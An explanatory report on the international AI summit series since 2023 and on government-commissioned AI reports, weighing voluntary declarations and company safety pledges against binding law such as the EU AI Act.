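# AI summits and government-commissioned reports: what they have produced, and how it compares with binding law

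## What the summits and reports are, and how they differ from law

Since 2023 governments have met about once a year at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and several have commissioned expert reports on its risks. The summits have produced joint declarations and public promises by companies, and the reports have provided evidence and advice, but none of these is law. Over the same period the European Union and a few other jurisdictions have passed AI statutes that regulators can enforce with fines.

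Much of this activity concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition that governments adopted in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do harm. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. A declaration can use a changing standard, but a statute usually needs a fixed one. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train counts as a "systemic risk" unless its maker shows otherwise.

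### Why governments turned to summits in 2023

Public interest in AI surged after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the argument over regulation grew with it, the technology news site DIGIT reported in June 2023. The European Parliament was then a week away from voting on its AI Act. Britain planned a summit instead. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised to bring countries, technology companies and researchers together to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks.

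Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave his reasons on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics. He did not conclude that Britain should legislate. In the passages that appear in GB News' *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". Yet he also refused to leave AI companies "marking their own homework", arguing that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and announced a state institute to assess them. Under this approach, the state examines the models, shares the evidence with other states, and delays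 rules until it knows more.

Geography also mattered, because frontier developers are based in a handful of countries. The states at Bletchley declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Britain wanted both the United States and China to attend, and both did.

Some people thought the caution was misplaced from the start. One academic in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* asked why governments were so reluctant to take any step towards hard regulation, and warned against using frontier AI as an excuse not to address the known harms of existing systems.

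### The series so far

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. Three more have followed, and governments have chosen hosts for 2027 and 2028.

| Summit and date | Host | Official theme | Main document | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI safety, with a focus on frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None among the leading AI powers |
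| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Statement: 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, all endorsers at Bletchley |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | "AI Action": public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
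| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | "AI Impact": welfare for all, happiness of all | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and international organisations | Nigeria and Türkiye, both endorsers at Bletchley |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – | – | – |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | – |

Signatory counts need some care because governments keep signing after a summit ends. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) gave 58 countries for Paris, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a fuller count of 63 signatories. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the New Delhi total rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. That figure includes bodies that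 are not countries. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, among the signatories.

Unlike the other summits, Seoul was a "mini summit", half of it online, and its leaders' session was smaller than the ministers' meeting the next day. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) explains, and its name does not appear under the ministers' statement. The drop from 28 countries at Bletchley to 10 in the Seoul Declaration therefore mostly reflects who took part. In Paris, by contrast, the United States and Britain did not sign, though both had endorsed all the earlier summit statements.

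The summit series has no treaty, charter or members, only guests. An Indian official told the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday* (2026) that picking a host "is like putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it": whoever signals first then negotiates with the others in the queue. In January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, urged governments to give this "improvised sequence of summits" a small standing staff, hosts chosen two years ahead, and an agenda planned jointly by three successive hosts. Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series had informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and judged that these limit its long-term influence on policy.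 Because there is no permanent office, nobody has the standing job of asking governments what became of the previous year's promises.

### Reports that sum up evidence and reports that give advice

At Bletchley, the participating governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Academics write the text, and a panel with representatives from the participating countries advises them. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the report's task was to "collate and distil" the latest research. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the full version, the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The report summarises evidence for governments and recommends no policy.

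As the summit closed, Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative, compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that periodically assesses climate science. Governments that would never agree on a regulation can still accept a shared account of what the models can do, and they have less to dispute when the report makes no policy recommendations.

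Unlike a synthesis, a policy report commissioned by a government or legislature contains experts' recommendations on what to do. California's governor ordered one in 2024 after vetoing a bill on the safety of frontier models, and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI worked in a similar way at the international level. Readers can judge a policy report's influence by comparing its recommendations with enacted law. A synthesis has no recommendations to adopt or reject, so its influence has to be judged by who cites it and whether officials or companies change a decision because of it.

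### How much each instrument obliges

Lawyers use "soft law" for declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct without legal force. Binding regulation means a statute, regulation or treaty whose breach has legal consequences. Several forms fall between a summit text and a fully enforceable statute. A text's wording is a poor guide to its legal status, because diplomats freely use "commit" and "resolve" in texts that create no obligation a court would recognise.

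**A declaration** is a text that governments endorse at a summit and that creates no legal duty. In the Bletchley Declaration, the model for such texts, the endorsing states "resolve" to cooperate and say that their agenda "will focus on" shared evidence and risk-based policies. No body checks whether they do. A state that broke the declaration would face some embarrassment at most, and a breach would be hard to identify because each country is free to follow its "national circumstances".

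**A company pledge** is more specific and no more enforceable. It is one form of voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. On the second day at Bletchley, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers met the leaders of ten countries and the EU, an occasion that the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The promise falls on the companies that made it. The new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, could do the testing, but only on models that a company chose to hand over. A company that goes back on its word pays in reputation. (If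 it misleads customers about its safety practices it may break consumer law, but that is a separate wrong.)

**A code of practice tied to a statute** falls between a voluntary commitment and binding law. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties underlying it are compulsory under the AI Act. A developer that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with those duties, while one that doesn't sign must show this by other means. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Withdrawing from the code carries no fine in itself, but the developer loses its simplest defence if the Office questions its compliance.

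A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

**A treaty** binds states, but treaties vary in how they are enforced. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI when delegates met at Bletchley, and opened it for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must report to one another periodically on how they carry it out, but it has no inspectors or fines. Ministers in Seoul invoked two older treaties in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government,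 2024). The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, and its members can suspend a violator's rights or take the case to the UN Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention is just as binding but has no inspectors.

The British chair of the Bletchley summit recorded that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Some wanted models to be presumed dangerous, at least above a certain level of capability, and kept from release until their developers proved otherwise. Only binding regulation could impose this rule on an unwilling developer.

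### Outputs and effects

An output is something a summit or report produces, such as a text, a pledge or a new body. An effect is a change in what somebody does or a reduction in risk. A new safety institute is an output. If the institute finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it before release, the fix is an effect. Outputs are easy to count and tend to be announced in a press release on the last day of the meeting. Effects take longer and often leave little public evidence.

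Confusing outputs with effects makes the summits look either better or worse than they are. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with several outputs: the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, the national institutes, the scientific report, and promises by companies to adopt safety frameworks (published documents on how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them). They also claim effects, including that the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence and laid groundwork for the EU's code. These claims are plausible, but the memo is a policy briefing that draws on a workshop with the organisers of earlier summits, and its many co-authors include Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind. Its evidence on effects is closer to testimony from participants than to measurement.

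It is also hard to establish what the summits caused. On 27 October 2023, five days before Bletchley, seven leading developers published their safety policies. British ministers had been pressing them to do so, and the timing makes it fairly likely that the summit prompted them to publish when they did. The timing does not show whether any of the seven went on to test a model more thoroughly or hold one back, or whether they would have done so anyway because they feared lawsuits or their own models.

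The same caution applies to law. A statute is an output on the day it passes, and a fine of 3% of turnover changes little if companies expect no regulator to impose it. Ahead of the Geneva summit, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argued in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* ("The Geneva AI summit must deliver results") that some summits end with a group photo and few change the course of events. He wants Geneva to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, plus standards and independent laboratories to test models that their makers now largely test themselves. Those would also be outputs, but they would make effects easier to see, because an independent laboratory can measure a model before and after its maker changes it.

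## The view that summits and reports lay the groundwork for law

Supporters of the summit series accept that its declarations and pledges are not legally binding. They argue that governments need a shared vocabulary for frontier AI, evidence of its dangers and staff who can test it before they can write good law on it, and that summits are the fastest way to get all three.

The fullest versions of this case come from a memo by Velasco and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, and from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the two groups share many people. Lucia Velasco has written for both, and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, is a main co-author of the Oxford memo. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's primary authors, is also judging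 his own work, since he led the British government's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

Supporters disagree about what the summits should lead to. The Oxford memo presents the series as a forum for dialogue that might help develop norms and standards, and does not call for a treaty. Belfield (2024), a co-author of the memo, went much further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketching an international agency that would eventually inspect frontier developers, with the summits as a stage on the way. Ahead of Seoul, the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2024) also wrote that the summits "can pave the way for an international agency on AI".

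### From shared terms to shared rules

A regulator cannot enforce a duty to control "severe" risks until someone decides which capabilities count as severe. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on such risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which further steps must follow, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Belfield expected later summits to make these agreements more explicit until they worked as common standards. He gives the example of protecting models from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for developers, and governments could agree which level each degree of danger requires.

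Governments also need to agree that the danger is real. Critics of an international AI agency point out that the main powers agreed on the scale of the nuclear problem in 1957 but have no such agreement on frontier AI. Belfield replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence, and that the summits and the scientific report will spread it. On this account, disagreement about risk is a reason to hold summits, because a treaty negotiated today would have to rely on assumptions about risk that nobody can yet confirm.

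AI safety institutes could help turn evidence into rules. Suppose the institutes of several countries agree on the steps for properly testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. If each government then requires those steps at home, the countries have a common standard without having signed a treaty. This is the clearest mechanism in these papers for turning a summit product into law, but a summit cannot complete it, because national legislatures have to pass the requirement.

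Working relations between rivals are harder to build if left until later. Before Bletchley, Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reported on a workshop where several participants thought that China would more readily accept a framework it had helped create, and that its AI policy would be open to influence only briefly. One participant objected that China's presence might make the meeting less productive. Britain invited China. A month before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, described the summit series as the only AI forum outside the UN where China considers itself a founding member.

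### Speed and attendance

Dennis and colleagues estimate that the summits' narrow focus is "potentially saving years" compared with building an institution in the usual way. Sixteen companies made safety pledges in Seoul just over six months after the Bletchley Declaration. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet binding by March 2026, a year and a half after it opened for signature, although 18 countries and the EU had signed it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The convention also does not target frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

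Comparing the speed of summits with that of binding law favours the summits, because a text that creates no duties needs no ratification. Speed also has a drawback. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) confirms that soft law on AI has grown much faster than hard law and cites a count of more than 600 soft-law programmes, but adds that many of them overlap or compete.

The argument that informal summits draw in more participants is stronger. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, written for GovAI, argues that the company pledges in Seoul could not have come out of a meeting designed for states, such as the G7 or G20. The Oxford memo adds that the lack of formal structure encouraged governments to commit themselves. The behaviour of the two leading AI powers fits this. China stayed out of the Seoul summit's texts but endorsed the next summit's in Paris, which the United States stayed out of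 before endorsing New Delhi's. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance. If so, a forum with binding rules would for now lack the country where most frontier developers are based.

### What worked at first, and what went wrong

The Oxford memo attributes the early results to the series' format. The Bletchley summit was small and its subject narrow. The next summit was always close enough to serve as a deadline, so companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had to present them in Paris. The memo also acknowledges some luck in the choice of host, since Britain knew the subject well and later hosts might not.

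Most of these conditions have since weakened. As the agenda widened from Bletchley to Paris, Velasco warned that leaders who already attend the G7, the G20 and Davos would skip another general meeting about AI. She and her Oxford co-authors blame the host-driven agendas and the lack of a permanent secretariat. The gap between summits has also grown, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva.

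The warning about focus proved right in New Delhi. India opened the event to 300,000 people, according to Brookings. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the declaration left out frontier AI altogether, and the company pledges focused much less on severe risks than those made in Seoul. While the summit was running, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance.

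The summit series also has more competition. In July 2026 the UN opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, one of several meetings covered in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Supporters justified the summits as the only forum devoted to the most capable AI systems. Other forums still lack that focus, but after New Delhi it is hard to say that the summits have it.

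### The proposed remedies

The Oxford memo proposes splitting the summit series into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group with significant AI capabilities would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading developers taking part, perhaps as observers. The memo suggests sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates. Track 2 would bring in many more countries to discuss uses of AI in the public interest, under an agenda set by the host. The split would let the series grow without forcing every topic into one declaration. It would also make the series somewhat less legitimate, because the list of sixteen includes no African or Latin American country, and the memo predicts complaints that the core group is an exclusive club.

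The small standing staff they propose would keep records across several summits, and each host would add its own people. They considered a fully independent secretariat but did not recommend it, because it would need money and long negotiations, and because governments might not trust the organisation that housed it. China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that supports several other AI initiatives. Belfield would give the secretariat the more specific job of checking between summits whether companies are keeping their promises.

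The memo's idea of joint planning by three successive hosts comes from the EU, where the Council's presidencies plan 18 months of work in groups of three. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to review earlier promises and discuss new scientific findings. But each host would keep the final say over what its own summit delivers, so it could still change the topic.

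The memo gave governments six months to name the next three hosts. They took longer but have now named them, which is real progress on planning. They have made less progress on the memo's other proposals. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argued again for the two tracks, the secretariat, the joint agendas and the technical meetings, so that larger crowds would not displace the work on frontier AI.

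The memo names political will, rather than design, as the main constraint. It also warns that too much structure could drive away the leaders whose interest makes the summits worth attending.

### How well the precedents fit

Belfield's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They grew stricter over the following decades, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. The comparison is popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

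Belfield argues that training a frontier model is a very physical process, in response to critics who object that inspectors can count uranium but not software. He projected that a training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. He also noted that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the nuclear goods under international export controls. He admits that his case weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power or across many sites.

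The larger problem with the precedent is that the IAEA had a founding statute before it had safeguards, so states joined a legal body and then tightened its rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave them a further reason to comply. Belfield's equivalent for AI would deny advanced chips to countries outside the system, but the summits have no comparable incentive. Nuclear history therefore supports starting with narrow binding rules but provides little evidence about starting without any.

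Climate diplomacy followed the same order, with less success. Governments created the UN climate conferences by treaty in 1992, and the treaty's secretariat has organised them since. The Oxford memo acknowledges that the AI summits would be taking the "reverse" path, with an institution growing out of the meetings, and that this may make later negotiations harder. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) recounts how slowly the conferences moved even with a treaty behind them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it, partly because China faced no limits. The core emission targets of the Paris Agreement, which came out of the 21st conference, are not binding. Perlo concludes that governments should start drafting binding terms on AI now, before the science is settled, as they did on climate. He grants that the analogy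 is loose. Far fewer countries control frontier AI, which should make a deal easier, but they also see one another as military rivals.

The ozone agreements are a more favorable comparison for the groundwork view, although the Oxford memo cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 only for its clear scope. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which asked for little beyond research and cooperation. Only two years later they agreed in Montreal to limit specific chemicals. But the Vienna Convention was already a treaty, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI, the same kind of treaty as the Vienna Convention, in which states agree on general terms first and add detailed protocols later.

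The closest parallel may be the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have coordinated their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses since 1996. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as an example of soft law that can build momentum towards treaties. It is weak evidence for that, because it is still voluntary after three decades. But its members write the agreed lists into their own export laws, and a company that breaks those laws can be prosecuted. Summits could work in the same way if governments agreed on common tests and thresholds and then wrote them into national law.

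### Whether an undemanding forum can become a demanding one

The main objection is that if governments and companies come because the terms are easy, they have reason to keep them easy. Before the Seoul summit, GovAI's *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* (Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues) warned that the summit series "could also sputter out". It said that international forums commonly become less productive, and that passivity spreads because participants notice how little effort the others are making.

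They reply that ambition spreads in the same way. They proposed routines that would continue from one summit to the next, with companies submitting updated safety policies every year and independent experts publishing comments on them. This would make it easy to spot any company whose policy had not improved.

Dennis and colleagues argue that locking in old promises may matter more than adding new ones, since asking for too much too quickly could drive members away from the summit series, especially while a new administration was taking over in Washington. That was sensible advice in January 2025, but some important government is always reluctant, and they offer no way to tell patience from stagnation. A minimal test would be whether each summit at least repeats the promises of the one before. The New Delhi summit failed this test because its declaration did not mention frontier AI.

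The two-track plan contains a better answer, because a core group could accept stricter terms without waiting for ninety other signatories. Chatham House, though sceptical of the big summits, similarly recommends working out solutions in small expert or regional meetings, then using the large gatherings to spread them. Perlo adds that a serious AI incident could change what governments will accept, and that they will move faster if a draft agreement already exists. Nobody can test that claim in advance, and it depends on someone having kept the draft up to date.

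According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), officials from Switzerland, the next summit's host, told an online workshop in May 2026 that they were considering how to give the series an institutional structure and continue its work. Participants asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each, and for some form of independent monitoring. The register would not make the commitments binding, but delegates in Geneva could use it to see which earlier commitments the new summit text had dropped.

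## The view that voluntary promises stand in for the rules that are needed

Most critics who want binding rules object to governments accepting pledges in place of rules that a court or regulator could enforce, not to governments meeting.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a standard textbook on AI, told the news agency AFP in New Delhi that it is "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell thinks unregulated competition could end in human extinction.

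Yoshua Bengio was gentler when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. He welcomed their promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but wrote that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The UK government included his remark in its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

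Human rights groups want law for other reasons. After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty International pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, which are already in use. It argued that pledges and industry standards do not replace enforceable regulation, as JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports.

Critics often treat three arguments as one, though each needs different evidence. They say that a company loses out to competitors if it alone keeps a costly promise, that companies drafting their own terms choose easy ones, and that a summit lets a government appear to act, which lowers the pressure to legislate.

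### Keeping a costly promise alone

Russell believes that the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire them. Some of them have told him so in private, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them."

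If this is right, we would expect companies to keep easy promises and abandon difficult ones as rivals catch up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which thousands of people signed and no company acted on. The letter is weak evidence for this prediction, because the companies never promised to pause.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would stop if it could not build those safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous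 AI development*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators stepping in.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it said it had introduced "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" (Anthropic, 2026). It moved the much harder goal of protecting its models from theft by hostile states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. This is what one would expect from the competition argument.

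In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund show that the old promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Having a regulator do the measuring would remove that incentive.

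The best evidence against a strong version of the argument has since come from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for rivals to do the same. He called this a substantial delay in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise may have had other causes, and the company continued its smaller-scale research. A harder test would be whether Anthropic still extends the delay if a rival overtakes it in the meantime.

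Amodei does not think that example is enough. In the same essay, he called for a law that would block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he argued that only legislation can ensure that most companies comply.

Competition can also spread good practices that are easy to adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. A plain tally of kept promises can therefore mislead. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, scores companies on their public conduct, but readers also need to know how hard each promise was to keep.

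Carried further, the argument also counts against national laws. *The Tragedy of Productivity* likens national AI regulation to labour standards under globalisation, where each country fears losing business to countries with laxer rules. The comparison is imperfect, because a factory can move abroad and still export its goods, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. National law is harder to apply to a model that a company trains and uses only in another country. Fauchet wants a global agreement for this reason, though the first step he proposes is for the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves, which would be another voluntary promise.

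### Companies writing their own terms

Even a company without rivals would prefer lenient commitments. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates several kinds of AI governance, AI developers "design the commitments, define the risks they address, and select the evaluation criteria". The paper gives voluntary commitments a failing grade for legitimacy. It notes that American officials and company executives negotiated the White House pledges of 2023 without public deliberation or a vote in Congress.

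In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a company may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still tell governments more. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of twelve leading companies have thresholds, with no common benchmark among them. One company could therefore release a model that another would hold back, and both would be honouring the commitments.

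If companies choose easy terms, their pledges should mostly describe what they already do. The Seoul commitments partly fit this pattern. OpenAI's representative compared them to a framework her company had adopted the year before, and Anthropic's framework was eight months old, but signatories without a framework had to write one.

New Delhi is a clearer case. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies there agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to test them better in neglected languages and cultures. Neither promise could stop a release. Some companies had already started publishing usage statistics. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), written a month earlier, cited Microsoft and Anthropic reports on where in the world people use AI. Mark Brakel of the Future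 of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

The same dispute followed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document that the White House and several leading companies released in autumn 2026. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, though he sees unanswered questions.

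Outside evaluators would help only if the companies did not control them. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asks who would select the independent evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. She also worries that companies would have too much influence over the funding and organisation of an industry-run standards body.

A better test of this argument is whether any pledge has required a company to do something expensive that it was not already planning. A good record of compliance would not refute the argument, because companies are likely to keep promises that require little of them.

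### Pledges as a reason to wait

Deshmukh and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warn that voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Amba Kak, a co-author of the essay and the institute's co-executive director, thought the New Delhi summit confirmed this. She told AFP, in a report published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She added that the American signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda.

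A minister who faces demands for a law can point to a pledge instead. During the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough after reports that some developers had not given the state's testers the access they had promised. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The ministry used the pledges to deflect a question about law, but this does not show that the government would have legislated without them. A government that dislikes regulation may host a summit and refuse a bill for the same reason.

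If summits lower the pressure to legislate, the governments most involved in them should pass later or weaker laws than similar governments that stayed away. Britain fits this pattern, since it still has no statute on frontier AI, but the EU took part in every summit and has the AI Act. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as measures that now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies first did voluntarily. This counts against the idea that pledges simply crowd out law, though legislators may have asked for little more than the companies had already offered. Drafting records could settle this if they showed officials cutting a stricter duty and citing the pledges as the reason.

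Ramos suspected in September 2026 that Amodei's first call for a slowdown was an attempt to head off regulation. That became harder to believe in November, when Amodei called in an essay for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

### Who shapes the text

Many people who would press for stricter terms have little part in writing them. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but rarely let it set the agenda or make decisions.

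Civil society's access to the summits has widened since 2023. Kak was one of only three civil-society representatives at Bletchley, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but restricted entry to the main summit. India added expert groups, accredited civil-society sessions and public entry. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that inclusion in New Delhi was "granted" and never "negotiated". Deshmukh and colleagues report that hosts have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also notes the weak presence of workers' organisations.

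These critics work for organisations that want a larger role, and their evidence is stronger on who was admitted than on who influenced the outcome. None of them compares a draft with the final text to show what wider participation would have changed. The summits suggest that admitting more people does not guarantee stricter commitments. New Delhi admitted far more people than Bletchley, and its declaration did not mention frontier AI. Legitimacy is a separate reason to include the people AI affects, even if including them would slow agreement.

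Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop on the Geneva summit asked for a formal role in setting the agenda, an account of how their contributions affected decisions, and help with travel costs and visas. The Oxford proposal for a small core group of governments would instead narrow participation in discussions of frontier AI.

### The case for promises first

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a law written too early may lock in the wrong duties. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety frameworks to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods, so companies should try imperfect commitments and keep revising them. He later led the drafting of the 2026 version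 of Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. The company backed a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. If a statute had copied the company's 2023 thresholds, a regulator would have faced the same uncertainty.

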